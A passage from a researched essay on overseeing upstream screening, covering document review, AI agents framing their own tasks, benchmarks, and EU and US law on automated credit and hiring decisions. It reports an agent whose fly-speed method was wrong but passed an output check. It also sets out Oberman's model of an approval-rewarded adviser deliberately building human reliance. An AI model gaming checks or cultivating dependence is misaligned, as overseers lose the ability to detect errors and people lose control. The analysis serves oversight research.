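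The LinkedIn plaintiffs had less success when they objected to any keyword search before the AI review. They argued that relevant documents without the right words would never reach the model. Beeler replied that such searches were normal, and that running the AI on the complete files of all 19 people involved would require processing several terabytes. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) notes that she might have taken this concern more seriously if the plaintiffs had shown that the 25 search strings were too narrow. She ordered the two sides to discuss the strings and did not rule out a more specific challenge.

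This rule saves money, but it requires the plaintiffs to find a gap in files they cannot see. They may find one if an email thread lacks a reply or if another source has a document that LinkedIn did not produce, but they are unlikely to notice that an entire subject is missing. The Cerebras agreement is more helpful because it requires a test of the documents that the search terms miss. If a party uses search terms and AI together, the other side can also sample what the combination excludes.

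Negotiation works best when both sides have skilled lawyers and enough money to use them. The Cerebras parties had both, and Twigger suspects they agreed in advance because their lawyers had been through expensive disputes in other AI copyright cases. A plaintiff with a small claim may be unable to pay anyone to examine prompts and elusion rates.

Systematic reviews have no opposing party. The researchers choose the question, write the criteria and check their own discards. RAISE is more cautious about the question than about the screening. It requires people to check in full any question a language model suggests, because the suggestion may be incomplete or biased. But those people are normally the researchers themselves. A patient group that thinks the researchers should have looked for a drug's side effects as well as its benefits can complain, but no judge can order another search.

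## AI agents that plan the work and report on it

An AI agent can interpret a person's request, plan the steps, gather evidence, drop options that look unpromising and write the summary that the person approves. Framing, scoping, triage and reporting then happen in a single run, and nobody else handles the work between stages. In a lawsuit, by contrast, one side writes the request, the other side's software searches the files, and lawyers can argue about the search.

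### Why did sales fall?

Suppose an online shop sold 10,000 items in May at $20 each. It raised the price to $22 and sold 9,000 in June. The manager asks an agent why sales fell.

The agent first has to decide whether "sales" means orders, which fell by 10%, or revenue, which fell by only 1%, from $200,000 to $198,000. It chooses orders and tests three possible causes of the drop: the price rise, a competitor's discounts and a fault in the shop's phone checkout. It estimates that the shop lost 500 orders to the price rise and 300 to the fault, and it finds no clear effect from the competitor. It reports the price rise as the main cause and recommends going back to $20.

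The main cause is correct, so the manager approves the report. But if the agent's own estimates are right, the monthly results would be:

| Choice | Orders | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 9,000 | $22 | $198,000 |
| Return to the old price | 9,500 | $20 | $190,000 |
| Keep the new price and fix the checkout | 9,300 | $22 | $204,600 |

The approved plan costs the shop $8,000 a month, while the repair would have brought in $6,600. The manager could have found this out by asking about revenue or other causes, but nothing in the report suggests either question.

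A patient reader could find the checkout fault in the agent's log. But suppose the other 200 orders disappeared because deliveries had become slow, and the delivery records are in a system the agent cannot open. The agent never considered that cause, so it isn't in any log. An elusion test would not help, because there is no set of unconsidered causes to sample. Somebody would have to think of slow deliveries independently.

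### A correct answer from one fly

The manager in this example has handed over both the investigation and the judgement about how to investigate. Passi and Singh call this "delegating discretion" in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and at either step it can depart from what the user meant.

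They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary lab work in a way scientists would accept. In one task, the agent had to use recordings of fruit flies to compare their speed when a small light was on and when it was off. The lab calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies.

The lead researcher called the agent's answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Its figures were within the permitted margin, so they would have passed a check of the output alone. But the team also examined its method and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

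The shortcut could easily fail on other data. If three flies move at 4, 5 and 6 millimetres a second, the middle fly's speed matches the average of 5. If they move at 2, 5 and 14, the shortcut still gives 5, but the average is 7. A reviewer who had seen only the first answer would have no reason to distrust the second.

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components. Applied to the sales report, they would mean:

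| Component | What the overseer needs | What the sales manager would need |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of what the system can and cannot do | To know that the agent cannot open the delivery records |
| Observation | A usable view of its steps and assumptions | To see all three causes and the choice of orders over revenue |
| Control | A way to direct and limit its work | To require a comparison of revenue under each remedy |
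| Intervention | The chance to correct or stop it in time | To reject the report before the price changes |

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done, and builders of the systems Passi and Singh observed concentrated on intervention and sometimes control.

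Complete logs do not solve this. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidents whose birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read for one simple question. An agent's own explanation would be shorter, but it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

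More detailed instructions can prevent some failures, but they take work to write. The laboratory team argued over whether to give agents a bare goal or spell out the steps. They worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the bare prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. Ordinary users face a similar problem, because specifying every step removes much of the benefit of delegating.

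The fieldwork is good evidence of how a bad method can go unnoticed. It does not show how often this happens, and the team was looking for failures in tasks it had designed.

### Can a review be both cheap and meaningful?

Relins and Birks argue that for much police work, human review cannot be relied on to catch a language model's errors. When a narrow tool produces a risk score, an officer can add context that the tool lacks. But when a language model synthesises documents, it does the analyst's job, and a reviewer can find an error only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out. Review provides little protection without that work, and doing it uses up most or all of the time the model saved. Relins and Birks therefore recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have methods and evidence for judging them on specific police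 tasks.

The argument is too strong as a general rule, because checking work is often quicker than doing it. In the biology laboratory, the lead researcher knew that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he or she could plot the position of two legs and see at once whether the lines rose and fell in opposite phase. If they did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But a quick check like this works best for the errors its designer had in mind. The same plot could look fine when every label was one video frame out of place, which can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

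Relins and Birks have a stronger argument about omissions. The sales manager could check the effect of the price rise with a chart or two, but to check that the report left out no important cause, the manager would have to think through the possible causes again, which is much of the original job.

A police force could compromise by having analysts redo a random tenth of the AI's work from scratch. It would keep up to 90% of the time saved and get an estimate of how often the AI missed something. But nine in ten cases would still go without a full check, which is hard to accept if a missed warning could leave someone in danger.

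### Asking what the request means

The agent could have avoided one mistake by asking whether "sales" meant orders or revenue. Researchers usually test whether agents catch such ambiguity by removing a detail from a complete request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a shopping test that deletes words such as "black" or "leather". The agent scores well if it flags the shortened requests as ambiguous and does not flag the complete ones. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of incomplete instructions, counts only questions and requests that the agent puts to the user. It gives no credit for doubts in the agent's private reasoning, which is sensible because the user cannot answer them.

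Even agents trained to ask clarifying questions do not always do so. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions, the highest rate among the methods compared, and answered the rest without asking. It correctly judged whether a question was needed for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. Agents without such training may differ widely in their strategies for asking, as models did on a set of 285 incomplete tasks cited in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026).

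Counting successes can hide the problem, as it did with the fly. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents use websites for a person whose surroundings they see in first-person images. On 28 tasks with ambiguous requests, four models made 112 scored attempts, of which 78 succeeded. The researchers then checked all 78 to see whether the agent had received an answer or found enough evidence before choosing an item, since the success count alone couldn't separate informed choices from lucky guesses.

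Asking more questions is not always better, since they take up the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tested questions about software tasks, which a simulated user answered. A model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions performed as well as GPT-5 with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose.

In tests that delete a detail, the experimenters know what is missing because they removed it. These tests reveal little about how often misunderstandings arise when nobody has removed anything, as with the sales manager's question. The manager and the agent might each think "sales" was clear while meaning different things by it.

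### How shopping agents pick a shortlist

An agent that understands a request can still consider too few options. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft researchers, studied this in a simulated market. AI agents acting for customers searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and made purchases. The larger version of the market had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating.

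The experiment measured what each customer gained:

gain = value of the order, if it meets every requirement − price paid

The value was twice the average price of the items requested. If a meal costs $20 on average, a suitable one is worth $40, and buying it for $18 gains $22. A $15 meal at a restaurant without the required seating counts as a $15 loss.

When the search system supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Results were worse with an ordinary text search, but the leading models still did better than a rule of always choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

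When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they had found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues report that this made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. A restaurant could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its offer. A customer who saw only the final purchase would not know that the agent had passed over a better offer, or had never contacted the restaurant that would have made one.

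These effects may differ in size today, because much stronger models have replaced the ones tested. Bansal and colleagues also suspect that their market's design contributed to the poor results with long lists. Agents that contacted more unsuitable businesses were more likely to receive a poor offer early, and then to accept it. A marketplace could reduce this problem by holding all offers until a deadline.

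### When the agent chooses better

A person who takes these choices back from an agent may make worse ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts at designing experiments in AI research. Its eight tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and protecting models against hostile prompts. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, to keep programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a chip designed for AI.

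They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. A supervisor who insisted on choosing each experiment would probably have got a worse result for more money.

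But the model did not choose the problem, as *rTaste* (2026) points out. In *rTaste*'s own test, agents read a paper and decide for themselves what to investigate. The models in TasteVal also received a clear score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores.

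The best experts were also more careful about chance. They first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. An agent with the same habit could easily mistake an ordinary monthly dip in sales for the effect of a price rise.

People may not be much better at choosing the problem, though. Anthropic, which makes Claude, built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agreed, but still estimated that human researchers would pick the preferred proposal only 77% of the time.

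TasteVal makes a good case for letting an agent plan the work when someone else has set the goal and can measure the result independently. Jaffe and Sherburn scored each final submission on data the model had not seen, so a confident report could not hide a poor choice of experiments. The sales manager has no such score, so if orders recover after the price cut, the report will look right even though revenue has fallen.

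### Reliance that grows with use

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly approve a system's work get less practice doing it, and so become worse at noticing mistakes. They cite reports of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

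They add that training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, and tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour such reports. They describe this as a potential feedback loop and do not show that it has happened. Much of their other evidence concerns chatbots and older kinds of automation, and they call for more research on how people's skills change when they supervise agents.

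Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long and changing plan. That difference is real, but people could still adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, which would directly help with missing options. A sales manager who had first written down "price, checkout, deliveries" would notice that the report covered only one of the three. Another remedy is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. An organisation could include reports with an important cause removed. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely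 on AI less.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models growing reliance mathematically. In the model, an AI adviser can only send messages, and the person is always free to ignore them. The share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice is ε (epsilon). After each round it changes as follows:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ (delta) is the share of existing reliance that fades, and η (eta) measures how strongly the adviser's message builds new reliance. New reliance can come only from the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, 1 − ε, so growth slows as ε rises.

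In Oberman's simplest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, the person always chooses the hard task. In the worst case, the adviser always recommends the easy one, so the person gets 0 when following the advice and 1 otherwise. The average value the person can guarantee is therefore 1 − ε.

Suppose nobody relies on the adviser at first and η is 0.1. With no fading, ε is 0.10 after one round. In the next, the adviser gains a tenth of the remaining 0.90, which brings ε to 0.19. The table continues this for a third round and adds a version in which 5% of reliance fades each time:

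| After round | ε, no fading | Guaranteed value | ε, 5% fading | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.185 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.729 | 0.257 | 0.743 |

If this continued indefinitely, ε would approach 1 without fading and two-thirds with fading. The guaranteed value is a worst case, so the person may not lose anything. A helpful adviser that always recommended the hard task would leave the person with the full value of 1, but the person would be less able to resist the advice if it became bad.

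An adviser rewarded for approval can have a reason to build reliance, because in the model people who rely on it more also rate it more highly. With Oberman's numbers, and if reliance doesn't fade, a reliance-building message sent in the first round lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises it by 0.1 in every later round. This increases the adviser's weighted total approval only if it gives each round more than half the weight of the one before. At a weight of 0.55, the best strategy is to build reliance for two rounds and stop when reliance (ε) reaches 0.19. At 0.9, the best strategy is to build it for 21 rounds, when ε is about 0.89.

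Oberman concludes that a single check at launch cannot guarantee safety, because the adviser's own messages change the quantity being checked. An external limit on ε would restrict how much control the person could lose. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough would remove the reason to build reliance. In an example with slower growth, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. Neither safeguard undoes harm from advice the person has already followed, and both would take away some useful help.

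The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway, and cannot use the advice to form a better plan. It represents all reliance with a single number, although someone might trust an agent's arithmetic and doubt its judgement. It also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skill that worries Mitchell and colleagues. The values of η and δ were chosen for illustration rather than measured from real users, so the difference between 15 and 16 rounds should not be used to decide how long a real session should be.

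Oberman compares the shrinking guarantee to agenda control. The comparison is loose because the person in the simplest example always knows the hard task exists. The sales manager, by contrast, could follow the agent's advice on only a few decisions and still never learn the checkout was broken.

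## Credit scores, job applications and the legal definition of a decision

Many legal rights and duties apply to "the decision". If the law counts only a person's final sign-off as the decision, there may be no duty to explain or supervise the software that settled the matter earlier. European and American lawmakers and judges have differed on which step counts as the decision.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs at a company. Software from an outside vendor scores the applications and rejects the 800 with the lowest scores. A manager reads the other 200 and hires ten people. The software therefore made 800 of the 990 rejections, or 81%.

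### A refused loan in Germany

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. It puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman, OQ, whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA.

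OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

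The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

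The court had to settle whether SCHUFA's score met three conditions:

- **It is a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court held that the term was broad enough to include calculating a score.
- **It is solely automated.** Nobody disputed this about the scoring itself.
- **It has a significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

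On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would have no duty under this rule to provide that information, and the bank, which might have the duty, generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. By treating the score as the decision, the court gave the duty to SCHUFA, which had the information.

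The ruling left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was illegal. The Wiesbaden court still had to check whether German law validly authorised it, and had serious doubts, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

### How much reliance is enough?

The Court of Justice set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. The judges took the lender's reliance on the score from the Wiesbaden court's description, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Future cases may be harder to decide. Suppose a bank refuses 60% of applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 55% of them on income alone, the score made little difference. If it would have refused 10%, the score decided the result for about half of them. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so a court would need evidence of what the bank would have done without the score.

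A bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. The World Economic Forum notes that regulators do not accept token review. The employee must have the authority to overrule the software and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

People who are free to disagree with software may still follow it closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group up to 90% of the time.

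That is the highest figure, and the recommendations were simulated. Participants could also read the résumés of people the AI had ranked lower, so the experiment measured automation bias, whereas the hiring manager in the example never sees the 800.

### When preparation escapes the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, policing and credit scoring. But Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system in one of these areas if it is intended for at least one of four purposes:

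- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task that is preparatory to an assessment

The exemption works somewhat like a categorical exclusion in US environmental law. Its rationale is that such systems normally do not "materially influence" the outcome. But a system whose purpose is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate them, for example by predicting their reliability or performance at work.

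The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption for "preparatory" tasks narrowly, which mostly prevents it from bringing back the argument that the Court of Justice rejected in SCHUFA's case. A tool that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but one that recommends how to decide a particular case is not. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can also be exempt if it does not filter out or hide any of them, or label some "less useful". Adding a human reviewer does not, by itself, make a system exempt.

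In hiring, the draft treats any analysis that affects who reaches the next stage as filtering, so the software in the example would be high-risk. Because it scores people, the profiling exception would rule out an exemption anyway. The European Commission's web page of examples, *Employment*, also describes a background check that may exclude applicants before anyone opens their files. The Commission classes it as high-risk, noting that although human review is "formally part of the process", the software heavily influences who advances.

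The draft also covers some choices made before anyone applies. An AI system that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications is high-risk. Choosing the qualifications is a framing choice, because they define a good candidate. Software that targets job advertisements at particular people can also be high-risk, because it affects who learns of a vacancy. Someone who never sees the advertisement is missing from the 1,000 applications as well as the 200.

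The European Commission's treatment of preparatory work is less convincing where it relies on a task's "proximity to the final human decision". An early filter can determine most of the result even if it is far from the final decision. One of the exempt examples is software that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. If 400 applicants hold a required certificate and the software fails to record it for 5% of them, a recruiter who searches for the certificate will not find those 20 people. The Commission says such a system has no material impact on selection, but that is true only if it records the details correctly or recruiters have another way to find the people it misses.

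Providers cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts that look harmless on their own. If the parts together materially influence an individual decision in a listed area, the Commission would assess them as one system. It applies the same principle to linked AI agents. The provider of an agent that gathers applications, drops some and summarises the rest could not claim an exemption for each step.

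The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Because exempted systems are registered, an authority could check a random sample of them, which would be harder with the undocumented exclusions at the US Interior Department. But the database does not include systems that their providers judged to be outside the high-risk areas altogether.

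The European Commission published its draft guidelines on May 19, 2026. It describes them as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), consultation ran until July 23, with a final version due by the end of the year.

### Does human oversight reach the rejected applicants?

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes overriding its output. A rejection by the hiring filter is an output, so an overseer would have to be able to put a rejected applicant back in the pool.

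But Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to read the rejected applications. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight is not "effective" unless someone reads at least a random sample of them. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which could settle this.

The European Union has also delayed these duties. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. It moved the high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products already subject to EU safety law from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on July 27, less than a week before the first original date.

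The Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that the Omnibus simplifies registration for exempt systems. Older systems may stay outside the high-risk rules until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For now, an applicant in the EU who is rejected by software can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR but not on Article 14 of the AI Act.

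### Applicants against Workday

In the United States, Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. He claims that Workday's AI tools discriminate in how they score, sort and screen applicants.

Workday's defence, that it does not reject applicants, resembles SCHUFA's. Federal discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, so it may not cover a software vendor.

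In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin in California refused to dismiss the main claims. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if its tools played a part in hiring decisions. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley's theory. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, the ruling rested partly on a wish to avoid loopholes in liability.

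On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the age-discrimination claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) proceed as a collective action. Mobley could notify other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday and been denied a "recommendation". Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports her view that a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire. The group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin did not consider that a reason to withhold notice.

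The ruling applied the low standard used at this stage of a case, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and the court will examine the evidence more strictly if the defendant later asks it to break up the group. Some employers can switch Workday's AI features on or off, so two rejected applicants may have faced different filters, or none, probably without knowing it.

The claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using this theory in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits could continue, and people had until March 7, 2026, to join this one.

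Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists two further defeats for Workday. In June 2026, Workday failed to remove claims under California law. In July, Lin refused to let it immediately appeal a ruling that allowed job applicants, as well as employees, to bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

The SCHUFA ruling that OQ won gives an individual access to rights such as an explanation and human intervention, even if the score was fair, but Mobley's claim depends on harm to a group. A 50-year-old whom the software wrongly rejected would have no such claim if it rejected younger people just as often.

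### "Principal basis" and "substantially assist"

Other American rules depend on how much weight a person gives the software. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to treat an AI system as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must take precautions with high-impact AI, such as testing it, assessing its impact and providing human oversight. The guidance covers agencies' own use of AI, so it would apply to the hiring filter only if the employer were a federal agency.

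The score was the only basis for the 800 rejections, but the manager could truthfully say that it played a small part in the ten hires. An agency that looked only at its hires might therefore conclude that the system was not high-impact.

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, counts screening as an employment decision. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that standard if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gave a score 30% of the weight and two interviews 35% each, the tool would fall outside the law, although the score could still decide many close cases.

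Employers that use a covered tool must notify candidates and have an independent auditor compare how often it selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose the 1,000 applicants include 500 men, of whom 120 pass the filter, and 500 women, of whom 80 pass:

impact ratio = women's pass rate ÷ men's pass rate = 16% ÷ 24% = 0.67

This calculation includes the rejected applicants, which most oversight of outputs does not. But the audit does not have to compare age groups, so it could miss the kind of discrimination that Mobley alleges. It also does not measure recall, so the impact ratio could be a perfect 1 even if the filter removed 40% of the best candidates of each sex.

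### Removing applicants or ranking them

The vendor could change the software so that it removes nobody. It would rank all 1,000 applicants, and the manager, who has time to read 200 applications, would read the top 200. The other 800 would fare no better, but under some definitions their legal position would be less certain:

| Definition | Software removes 800 | Software ranks everyone, manager reads 200 |
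|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | An automated decision about each of the 800 | Probably the same, if the manager almost never reads further |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | High-risk | High-risk |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer must be able to restore an applicant | Overseer must be able to disregard the ranking |
| US age-discrimination law | Vendor may be liable as the employer's agent | Vendor may still be liable, if a low score counts as a recommendation |
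| "Principal basis" (federal agencies) | Met for the 800 | Probably met, but an agency could dispute it |
| New York City's law | Covered | Probably covered, but an employer could argue that the manager's judgement counted more |

The entries for the AI Act assume that the Commission adopts its draft guidelines in their current form and that the Act's duties already apply. Article 6(3) handles the change best because the draft guidelines treat ranking as a form of evaluation, whatever the manager does with the result. Tests based on reliance require evidence of the manager's behavior, such as how often he or she opened an application below the top 200. An employer may have that evidence in its software logs, but a rejected applicant does not.

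An employer could replace the AI with a simple rule that rejects anyone without a degree. The AI Act and New York's law might not cover this rule, because the Act does not cover every automated system and New York's law applies only to tools based on techniques such as machine learning and statistical modelling. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, because it covers solely automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. A rejected applicant could use it to contest the result, but not necessarily the degree requirement, which the employer chose before anyone applied.

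## What the cases share, where they differ and which oversight designs follow

A job applicant who can contest a rejection, but not the degree requirement behind it, has a remedy for only one kind of upstream error. The other cases have gaps too, in different places:

| Case | What was settled upstream | By whom or what | Can anyone observe the discards? | Can the choice be undone? | Who could object | What exposed it |
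|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution in Gary | Whether the city discussed regulation | Local leaders wary of U.S. Steel | No, because nobody drafted a proposal | Yes, but not the harm from the delay | Residents who raised it themselves | Comparison with East Chicago |
| Illinois reservoir | That two users must share one water source | The Army Corps, following the applicant | Only by working out the missing plans | Yes, after years in court | Landowners and the Sierra Club | A lawsuit |
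| Sorting public comments | Which concerns reach which expert | A language model and a list of categories | Yes, in the original letters | Yes, until the agency decides | Letter writers, if they learn of the omission | Comparison with experts' sorting |
| Child-welfare calls | Which families get a visit | Screeners with a risk score | Partly, through later records | Yes, but not harm in the meantime | Screeners; families had little say | Linked records and an outside audit |
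| Federal contracts and grants | Which items to cancel, and by what test | DOGE staff and a language model | Yes, every threatened item was listed | Partly | Agency staff, then grant holders in court | Journalists and a lawsuit |
| Mammograms | Whether one or two radiologists read the images | A risk score and a cut-off | Yes, through later cancers | Yes, but not a late diagnosis | Women who notice symptoms | A randomised trial |
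| Document searches | Which documents people read | Search terms and software | Yes, by sampling | Usually, until the case or review ends | The opposing party; in medicine, nobody similar | Samples of the discards |
| AI agents | What the request meant and which causes to test | The agent | Only what it considered and logged | Depends on what the user has done since | The user | Researchers who examined the method |
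| Credit and hiring | Who gets a person's attention | A score and the company using it | By the company, not the applicant | Yes, until the job or loan is gone | Applicants, through regulators and courts | Individual complaints and lawsuits |

Ordinary review exposed few of these choices. Most came to light through a lawsuit, a research project or a comparison with somewhere else. This is partly a selection effect, since the table can include only choices that someone exposed, and nine cases cannot show how many stay hidden.

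Gary's leaders and the Army Corps are among the bad cases and did not use AI, so its use does not distinguish the bad cases from the good ones. Software can even make it easier to check what was discarded, because it can keep every letter or application it filters out.

The people who hold the material that was screened out seldom have a reason to look at it. Rejected job applicants, for example, have a grievance, but the employer holds their applications. Lawsuits are the main exception, because the opposing party wants the documents that were left out.

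### Three failures that need different remedies

The cases contain three kinds of failure:

- **A good case wrongly discarded.** The definition was sound but the sorting went wrong, as with a relevant email that the software marked irrelevant.
- **A missing option.** Nobody considered it, so it is not in the discard pile. The separate water sources in Illinois are an example.
- **A wrong question.** The work answered something other than what mattered, as when DOGE asked whether a grant related "at all" to DEI.

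No single design catches all three reliably:

| Design | Good case wrongly discarded | Missing option | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of discards | Yes, unless such cases are very rare | No | No, if the checkers use the same definition |
| Published list of exclusions, with reasons | Sometimes, if someone recognises their own case | Only if someone considered it and dropped it | Sometimes, if a reason gives it away |
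| Reviewer's power to add or amend | Only if the reviewer knows of the case | Yes, if the reviewer thinks of it | Yes, if the power covers the question |
| Independent second framing | No | Often | Often |
| A say in the scope for those affected | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Approval of the question before work starts | No | Rarely | Yes, if the approver is independent |

### Dividing 100 hours between files and discards

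Sampling discarded cases takes time that reviewers could spend on the cases forwarded to them. In the invented complaints office, 400 of the 10,000 complaints had merit, and the software forwarded 1,000. Suppose an auditor has 100 hours to look for valid complaints that failed, which could be among the forwarded complaints that the official dismissed or the 9,000 that the software discarded.

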